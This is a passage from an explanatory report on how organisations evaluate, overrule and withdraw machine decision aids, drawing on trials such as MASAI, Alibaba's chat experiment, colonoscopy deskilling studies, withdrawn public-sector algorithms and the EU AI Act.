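N = 7.84 × (a + c) / (a − c)²

patients, or about 7,300. (The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which are the values of the normal distribution for those two percentages.) The number of extra biopsies depends on whom it checks.

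| Patients checked, besides those she flags | Patients in the trial | Extra biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 7,300 | 5,500 |
| Everyone whom only the machine flags | 7,300 | 1,700 |
| A random quarter of those whom only the machine flags | 22,200 | 1,300 |

Checking only the disagreements avoids about 3,850 biopsies of patients whom neither the expert nor the machine flags. Those patients have only about two cancers among them, so the hospital would have to biopsy roughly 1,750 of them to find one. But if it biopsies none of them, it learns whether the expert or the machine misses more cancers but not how many they both miss. That number could be much larger than two if their mistakes overlap.

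Checking a random quarter of the disagreements takes three times as many patients as checking all of them, because each cancer in the sample stands for four, so chance affects the result more. A hospital network with many patients might still prefer sampling because it requires fewer extra biopsies.

### Who bears the cost of a check

The 1,700 extra biopsies would find about 42 cancers that the dermatologist had missed, and the other patients would have a needless procedure. As in the first example, a patient whom only the machine flags has a 2.5% chance of cancer, so the biopsies are worthwhile anyway if the action threshold is below 2.5%. If the threshold is higher, the procedure isn't worthwhile for these patients on average, so they need to know this and be free to refuse. But if many refuse, those who agree may not be typical.

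The nearest real example is ScreenTrustMRI, a breast screening trial described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The researchers invited women whose mammograms had been negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Among those who agreed to take part, they chose at random who would get an MRI scan. The scans show whether the machine had flagged cancers that screening missed. Comparing the two groups over 27 months can show whether the extra scan prevents advanced cancers. The trial does not scan women with low scores, so it provides little information about cancers that both the radiologists and the machine miss.

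MRI scanners are expensive and trained staff are scarce, which limits how many women a hospital could check this way. Other checks are harder to justify, whatever they cost. To confirm that an infant's kidney is obstructed, for example, doctors may have to give the infant a radioactive tracer and insert a catheter.

In bail, a random check would mean releasing some defendants whom both the judge and the machine consider dangerous, which would put other people at risk without their consent. A shop can use random checks much more freely, because keeping a few unpromising products on its shelves costs little.

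### Independent readings and long follow-up

A second opinion is cheaper than a biopsy, but it has to be independent. An NHS clinician who checks DERM's proposed discharges already knows what the machine proposed, whereas in a blinded reading the clinician and the machine each assess the case without access to the other's result.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the machine's result. If the machine's score was above a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Cases that only the machine flagged could therefore get further tests. But such a meeting can still dismiss them, so some of the machine's correct warnings may remain unverified.

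A second reader can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and trained staff disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time. An organisation that counted every disagreement as a machine error would have greatly overcounted the machine's errors.

Long follow-up can reveal what all the readers missed. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares an older and a newer version of the software on both interval cancers and cancers found at screening. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the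 figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. A hospital with records only of the cancers found at screening would have concluded that the new version was better at finding cancer, although it improved only on cancers that screening was already finding.

Some interval cancers are not mistakes, because they were not yet visible at the screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists therefore re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. They classified each case as a missed cancer, a case with minimal signs or a true negative, and checked whether the machine had marked the right place. The length of follow-up also matters, because a slow-growing cancer may not come to light for many years, and until then the woman is recorded as healthy.

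### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial combined random assignment with long follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the machine scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists look for cancer. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

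| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That analysis also found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about 12 in 100 mammograms must still have had a second reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. The radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

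The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly, but the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers present these figures only descriptively.

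The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI, so it can rise even if interval cancers do not fall. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval.

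Finding the extra cancers earlier may still have helped the women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. But some cancers that would never have caused harm may also look like this. Longer follow-up, including later screening rounds, would give better evidence.

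MASAI compared radiologists working without the machine to radiologists working with it. It had no group in which the machine decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the machine. It also had no group in which a single radiologist worked without the machine, and it did not separate the effect of using the machine to sort mammograms from the effect of using it to help radiologists read them. For a hospital that now uses two radiologists, the trial is strong evidence for adopting the arrangement it tested, but not for letting the machine work alone.

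### Merchants who keep unprofitable products

No trial appears to have randomly assigned real cases to an expert alone, a machine alone, or both together. An experiment at a car parts retailer came close to comparing supervised with unsupervised machines, which MASAI did not do. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a tool that recommended removing products from particular stores. The company's merchants could overrule its recommendations.

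For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants' decisions in the rest. This let it measure what it earned by removing products that the merchants wanted to keep. If merchants always had the final say, the company's records would not include that outcome.

The merchants' overruling reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. It increased profits for products whose sales were still growing, but decreased them for mature and declining products. A likely explanation is that a new product's sales history is a poor guide to its future, while the merchants may know why customers have started to buy it. For older products, the tool has a long record to work from.

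The company could therefore do better by letting merchants overrule the tool only for growing products than by banning overruling or allowing it everywhere. The experiment covered only recommendations to remove products, so merchants might do better or worse with other decisions.

### Taking over from a machine at Alibaba

A machine can change an expert's work on cases the machine never handles. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. The machine itself answered customers' questions in a live chat, while a customer service worker supervised it and could take over.

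In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to use the machine. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the machine arrived. Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the machine to handle, and workers in both groups dealt with the rest themselves.

The machine shortened the average standard chat by about 15% but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise was statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data by hour but not by day, so it could be chance, or the machine may have left some problems unsolved.

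On the other chats, workers with the machine were rated 0.09 points higher. They switched between chats less often, apparently because the machine had taken over some of their work. The gain was small, but these chats were 94% of the total, so it offset the loss on the standard chats. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

If Alibaba had randomly assigned chats instead of workers, the same workers would have been in both groups. The improvement in their other chats would then have raised both groups' results, so the comparison would not have measured it.

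Wang and colleagues also examined how the machine's chats ended. They matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled alone.

| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm called in the worker for a technical problem | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| An algorithm called in the worker because the customer was upset | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
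| The worker took over on her own initiative | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| The machine finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The durations are exact conversions of the researchers' logarithmic estimates. The paper reads the estimates directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% instead of 50% and 64.6% instead of 48%.)

Workers could rescue a chat when the machine had a technical problem, although it took longer. They did much worse when an algorithm brought them in because a customer was upset. In those chats they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical problems, and looked less actively for a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because the chat already seemed lost, and that taking over earlier would help.

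That advice is plausible, but this part of the study was not randomised. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, but could not know which customers in the control group would have become upset with a machine. Upset customers give low ratings whoever helps them, so some of the 0.93-point loss may be due to the customers rather than to how workers took over. Workers who stepped in early may also have chosen chats that were easier to save. Alibaba could test the advice by randomly varying how soon its algorithm calls in a worker.

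Customers rated the chats that the machine finished alone 0.86 points lower, even though these had gone smoothly enough that nobody stepped in. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so an organisation that judged the machine by solved problems would reach a different conclusion from one that judged it by customers' ratings.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

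A biopsy reveals whether a mole is cancerous without affecting the mole's diagnosis, but many other actions change the outcome that the machine predicted. If a nurse acts on a machine's warning and stops a patient from deteriorating, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. A doctor's correct warning could look like a false alarm for the same reason in the Chinese pregnancy records.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The machine has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80 of those patients and 90 others. The staff treat everyone it flags.

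| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 90 | 130 | 162 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Flags that look correct | 47% | 24% | 5% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| **All patients who deteriorate** | **100** | **60** | **28** |

The machine is equally accurate in all three columns, but its apparent accuracy falls as it prevents more deteriorations. A hospital that monitored only apparent accuracy might abandon the machine while it was preventing 72 of every 100 deteriorations.

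The staff might make the same mistake. If they lost trust in the machine and stopped acting on its warnings, more of the flagged patients would deteriorate and the warnings would look correct again. Their trust could then swing back and forth like that of the hesitating expert in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, but for a different reason, since acting in the model reveals the true state of a case without changing it.

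Retraining the machine on the misleading record can give it a real fault. The new version would learn that patients like those the old version flagged are fairly safe. It might then stop flagging them, and they would no longer get the treatment that had kept such patients safe.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Suppose a machine predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die, although 40 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors trust the prediction and withdraw treatment from all 100, those 40 die too, and the machine appears to have been right every time.

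A fall in measured accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. *Validation is not enough* (2026) follows clinical prediction systems after hospitals started using them. Two of them ranked patients correctly 82% and 80% of the time in validation, but only 78% and 75% of the time more than six months after deployment. The actual differences in risk between patients had also become smaller than the systems predicted. The systems may have deteriorated, but successfully treating the high-risk patients could produce the same pattern.

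### Separating the machine's accuracy from the effect of acting

The most direct correction is to hide some of the machine's warnings at random. In the example, 10,000 patients would produce 1,700 warnings. Suppose the hospital hides 170 of them and the staff treat those patients as usual. If the treatment that follows a visible warning prevents half of the deteriorations, about 80 of the 170 patients (47%) will deteriorate, compared with 24% of those whose warnings the staff saw. The 47% measures how often the warnings are right, and the difference between 47% and 24% measures how much acting on them helps.

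Hiding warnings to get this information harms patients, because about 40 of the 170 deteriorate when a visible warning would have prevented it. Hiding them is easiest to defend while the hospital doesn't know whether warnings help, and becomes harder as evidence of benefit builds up. Experienced nurses may also notice and treat some of these patients without a warning, so outcomes in the group with hidden warnings reflect usual care rather than no care.

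Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomisation where it is ethical and affordable, and list several alternatives. A hospital can introduce the machine one ward at a time and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. It can also forecast from past trends what would have happened without the machine, and compare the forecast with the actual results. Both methods can mislead if something else changes at the same time, such as staffing or the kinds of patients admitted.

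Another method, regression discontinuity, compares patients just below and just above the machine's warning threshold. Suppose a warning appears at a score of 60. Patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but staff receive a warning only about those who score 61. If 30% of patients just below the threshold deteriorate, and 18% of those just above it do, the warning prevents about 12 deteriorations per 100 patients near the threshold. The effect may be larger or smaller for patients with much higher scores. The method fails if nurses can see the scores and start treating patients at 58 or 59.

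*AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends off-policy evaluation before a hospital tries any of this on patients. This method uses records of past decisions to estimate what a different way of deciding would have achieved. It can help a hospital choose which machine to test, but it has the same problem of missing outcomes as the bail and hiring studies.

Monitoring can also account for how staff respond to the machine's warnings. El Arab and colleagues describe research by Kim and colleagues (2025) showing that this could avoid harmful decisions to retrain a machine. It requires a hospital to record whether the staff saw each warning, what they did about it, and what happened to the patient.

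## When machines are withdrawn

In theory, an organisation should abandon a machine if the expert would decide better alone. In practice, a press report, a court case or a large loss prompted most of the withdrawals that researchers have documented. Few organisations explained the decision publicly, let alone published a comparison of the machine with their own staff.

### A sepsis alarm, two child-welfare scores and a house buyer

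Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, supplied several hundred hospitals with a machine that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors and nurses could disregard the warnings. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the machine off because it was raising too many false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the following year that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis among patients.

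Wong and colleagues, also at Michigan, then tested the machine on about 38,000 hospital stays from before the pandemic. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. In response to such findings, Epic rebuilt the machine with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) therefore class it as a machine that its owner repaired rather than abandoned.

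Oregon's Department of Human Services gave its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate, but the staff made the final decision. In 2022, after four years, the department decided to drop the score. Johnson and colleagues note that this was two weeks after an Associated Press story, which had led a US senator to ask the department about racial bias. The story was mainly about the machine in Allegheny County that had inspired Oregon's, and Allegheny County kept its machine. Oregon said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. We can't tell from these events whether its staff made better decisions with the score or without it.

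Illinois stopped using Rapid Safety Feedback, a child-welfare machine, in 2017. According to the *Chicago Tribune*, it had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury, yet other children died with little warning from it. The head of the agency concluded that it was not predicting the bad cases. Probabilities that high for so many children were clearly wrong. But nobody could tell from the deaths alone how many of the machine's warnings had been useful, because some may have led staff to protect a child.

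Zillow, an American property company, had much better information about outcomes. Its Zillow Offers programme used price forecasts to make cash offers for houses, which the company then renovated and resold. In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the programme, because house prices had been much harder to forecast than it expected. It had just reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $300 million.

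Zillow learned resale prices only for the houses it bought, and those were the houses whose owners accepted its offers. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $300,000, and the machine values half of them at $290,000 and half at $310,000. Its valuations are right on average. But if the company offers those amounts and owners know what their houses are worth, only the owners with high offers will accept, and the company will overpay by $10,000 on every house it buys. So part of the problem may have been how Zillow used its forecasts. It stopped buying houses but kept publishing estimates of home values.

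### Which reasons recur

The largest collection of such cases is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from a research group called the Data Justice Lab. It covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. It lists every reason that seemed to have contributed, so most systems are counted under more than one reason.

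| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The public body doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
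| The company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about effectiveness played a part in half of the cases, so accuracy clearly matters to public bodies. But an official may start to doubt a system because of a newspaper story or a single bad case, without any measurement of its performance. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that appear to have come before any use, so there was probably no local record of performance to examine.

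The German state of Baden-Württemberg came closer to basing its decision on evidence about the machine itself. It was trying out PRECOBS, a program that predicts crime, and asked outside researchers to evaluate it. Their review contributed to the state's decision not to continue using it.

In other cases, better predictions would not have solved the problem. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped a system for detecting benefit fraud because it violated the right to privacy. In Australia, an automated system wrongly told thousands of people that they had received too much in benefits. Its record matching was prone to error, but the government made the damage worse by requiring people to prove that they owed nothing. Redden and colleagues report that the system ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

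Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with the algorithm being abandoned. In most of those 24, the decision came from an organisation that developed or used the algorithm. Few organisations explained the decision publicly, and those that did usually mentioned harm to people. Publicity made a quick decision more likely. Court cases took much longer and could be expensive. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent more than 2,000 hours and $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

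Organisations also found it harder to abandon a machine that other work depended on. They can return to their experts only if they still have them. After courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to find a new way of assessing people quickly, for example by training human assessors.

Both collections rely mainly on public sources, so they miss machines that fall out of use without publicity. There may be no report when a hospital lets a licence expire, nurses stop reading the alerts, or a company drops a machine after a disappointing test. These are also the cases in which measured accuracy is most likely to have been the deciding factor. The collections therefore show that accuracy is seldom the deciding factor in public controversies, but they don't show how often it is the deciding factor in withdrawals generally.

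### Taking the machine away from beginners

Even a well-founded withdrawal can go badly if people have come to depend on the machine. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 291 people online. Each participant made 60 investment decisions, and the right choice depended on whether a market was in a high or a low state. Four fictional advisers gave opinions on the state, and which of them were most reliable depended on the wider economic situation. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, so they could gradually work out how to use the advice.

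For the first 30 decisions, 149 participants also saw predictions from a machine that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions then stopped without warning. The other 142 participants never saw any predictions.

| | Right choices, first 30 decisions | Right choices, last 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Had the machine at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the machine | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Participants who had used the machine did worse after losing it than those who had never had it. The gap was about five percentage points at first and had almost closed by the last few decisions. The significance tests on the overall gap seem to treat each person's 30 decisions as independent, which would overstate how certain the gap is.

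While participants in the study by Bauer and colleagues had the machine, they followed it more and more but did not get better at noticing when it was wrong. By chance, the machine's first prediction was wrong for 12% of them, about 18 people. These participants went on to overrule it in 26% of cases, compared with 20% for the others. After the machine was withdrawn, they were right 65.4% of the time, about as often as people who had never had it, while the others were right 61.4% of the time. With so few people, the difference could be luck, but it suggests that a little early distrust may help beginners learn.

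Having the machine for a while was still better than never having it. Each participant made about three and a half more correct choices while the machine was available and about one fewer after it was withdrawn. An organisation might not accept that trade-off in a job where a single mistake can do great harm.

These participants were beginners who had failed to learn a skill. Most of the evidence on whether experienced professionals can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy.

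### Experienced doctors without the machine

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced a machine that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies from the three months before the machine arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

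| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the machine arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, machine off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, machine on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the machine fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists used to the machine become less attentive when it is off. On average, endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

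Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas were more than twice as common in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

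Even with the machine on, endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps they had become so inattentive that the machine only partly made up for it. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection, whether the machine was on or off. The study had no comparison group of centres that went without the machine during the same months, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

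Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the result Budzyń and colleagues reported. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a source of hypotheses for better trials to test.

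In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a machine (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the machine | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
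| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The machine helped the less experienced endoscopists but not the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after its removal than before its arrival.

Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using their machine on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using theirs. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the machine is gone. The two studies also used different machines and measures of success.

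The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced ones did their last examinations on average 17 months after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer after the machine was removed, although the aim was 100.

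### Which skill to compare the machine with

An organisation adopting a machine naturally compares it with the expert's performance at the time, but when it considers abandoning the machine, it needs to know how well she would do without it now and how quickly she would improve.

Suppose the machine caused the whole fall in detection in Poland. In 1,000 examinations, endoscopists would have found adenomas in 284 patients before it was introduced. They would now find them in 253 with the machine and 224 without it. A centre that compares today's results with and without the machine will keep it, because it adds 29 patients. But the centre will regret adopting it if it looks at the earlier results, because even with the machine it now finds adenomas in 31 fewer patients.

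Regretting the adoption of a machine is not enough reason to abandon it, because the experts' old skill does not return at once. If unaided detection stayed at 224 for six months and then returned to 284, the centre would need almost another six months to make up for the patients it had missed. If the skill never returned, abandoning the machine would leave the centre permanently worse off. A machine can therefore become the better choice because it has weakened the experts' skill, even if the machine itself has not improved.

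The same problem affects randomised trials run after doctors have become used to a machine. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if unaided performance has fallen, the group without the machine does worse than doctors did before they used it, so the trial exaggerates the machine's benefit. A silent trial before adoption avoids this. The organisation should keep the results, since it may not be able to measure the original skill later.

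An organisation can also try to preserve the skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend regular practice with the machine off, in routine work or simulations, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They think some loss of unaided skill can be harmless, because a doctor who no longer has to search every image for polyps may pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, the loss becomes unsafe if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the machine is absent or wrong.

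Switching the machine off for practice can harm patients. Among the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, detection was 7.6 percentage points higher with the machine. If a clinic switched it off for a tenth of their examinations, they would miss such polyps in about eight more patients per 1,000. Switching it off would apparently not reduce detection by the experienced group, but then the clinic has little reason to give them the machine. Simulations avoid the harm to patients, though they take up staff time.

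Practice with the machine off may also not preserve the skill. In Poland, the machine was off for 47% of the examinations after it arrived. If the machine caused the fall, working without it almost half the time was not enough to preserve the skill.

An organisation may need experts who can work without its machine, even if it never intends to abandon it. The Michigan hospital had to switch off its sepsis alarm at the start of a pandemic, when its staff were under great pressure. Bauer and colleagues add that when conditions change and a machine stops working, people have to make the decisions until enough new data exist to retrain it.

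### Rules on overruling and suspending

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both overruling a machine in a single case and stopping its use. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and the courts.

Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. She must be able to disregard or reverse the machine's output, decide not to use the machine in a particular case, stop it, and remain aware of her own tendency to rely on it too much. In *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) concludes that oversight is only a formality unless it offers a real alternative to the machine's output.

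Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to monitor how they work and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organisation has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system. This test differs from the one in the theory, because a machine can be slightly worse than the expert without presenting such a risk. Neither article specifically requires an organisation to measure how well its experts would do alone.

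Neither duty applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, whose publication on 24 July 2026 Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring;
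- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which in the original Act include those on medical devices.

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and giving an expert the formal power to overrule the machine may not be enough to avoid those restrictions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to banks, where an employee formally made each lending decision. As Barot describes the case, employees always relied on the score and never contested it, so the court treated the score as an automated decision. The law may therefore treat a machine's output as an automated decision if an organisation's experts have stopped overruling it, even if they stopped for the good reason that the machine is better than they are.

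Professional bodies have paid more attention to the expert's skill. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about the loss of skill in its 2019 guidelines, and has since issued a curriculum for using AI safely. NICE's conditions for DERM in England, where the EU Act does not apply, are more definite than the Act about withdrawal. Article 26 of the Act allows an organisation to keep using a machine until it has reason to think there is a risk. NICE's recommendation of DERM lasts three years, and the case for routine use still has to be made when it ends.
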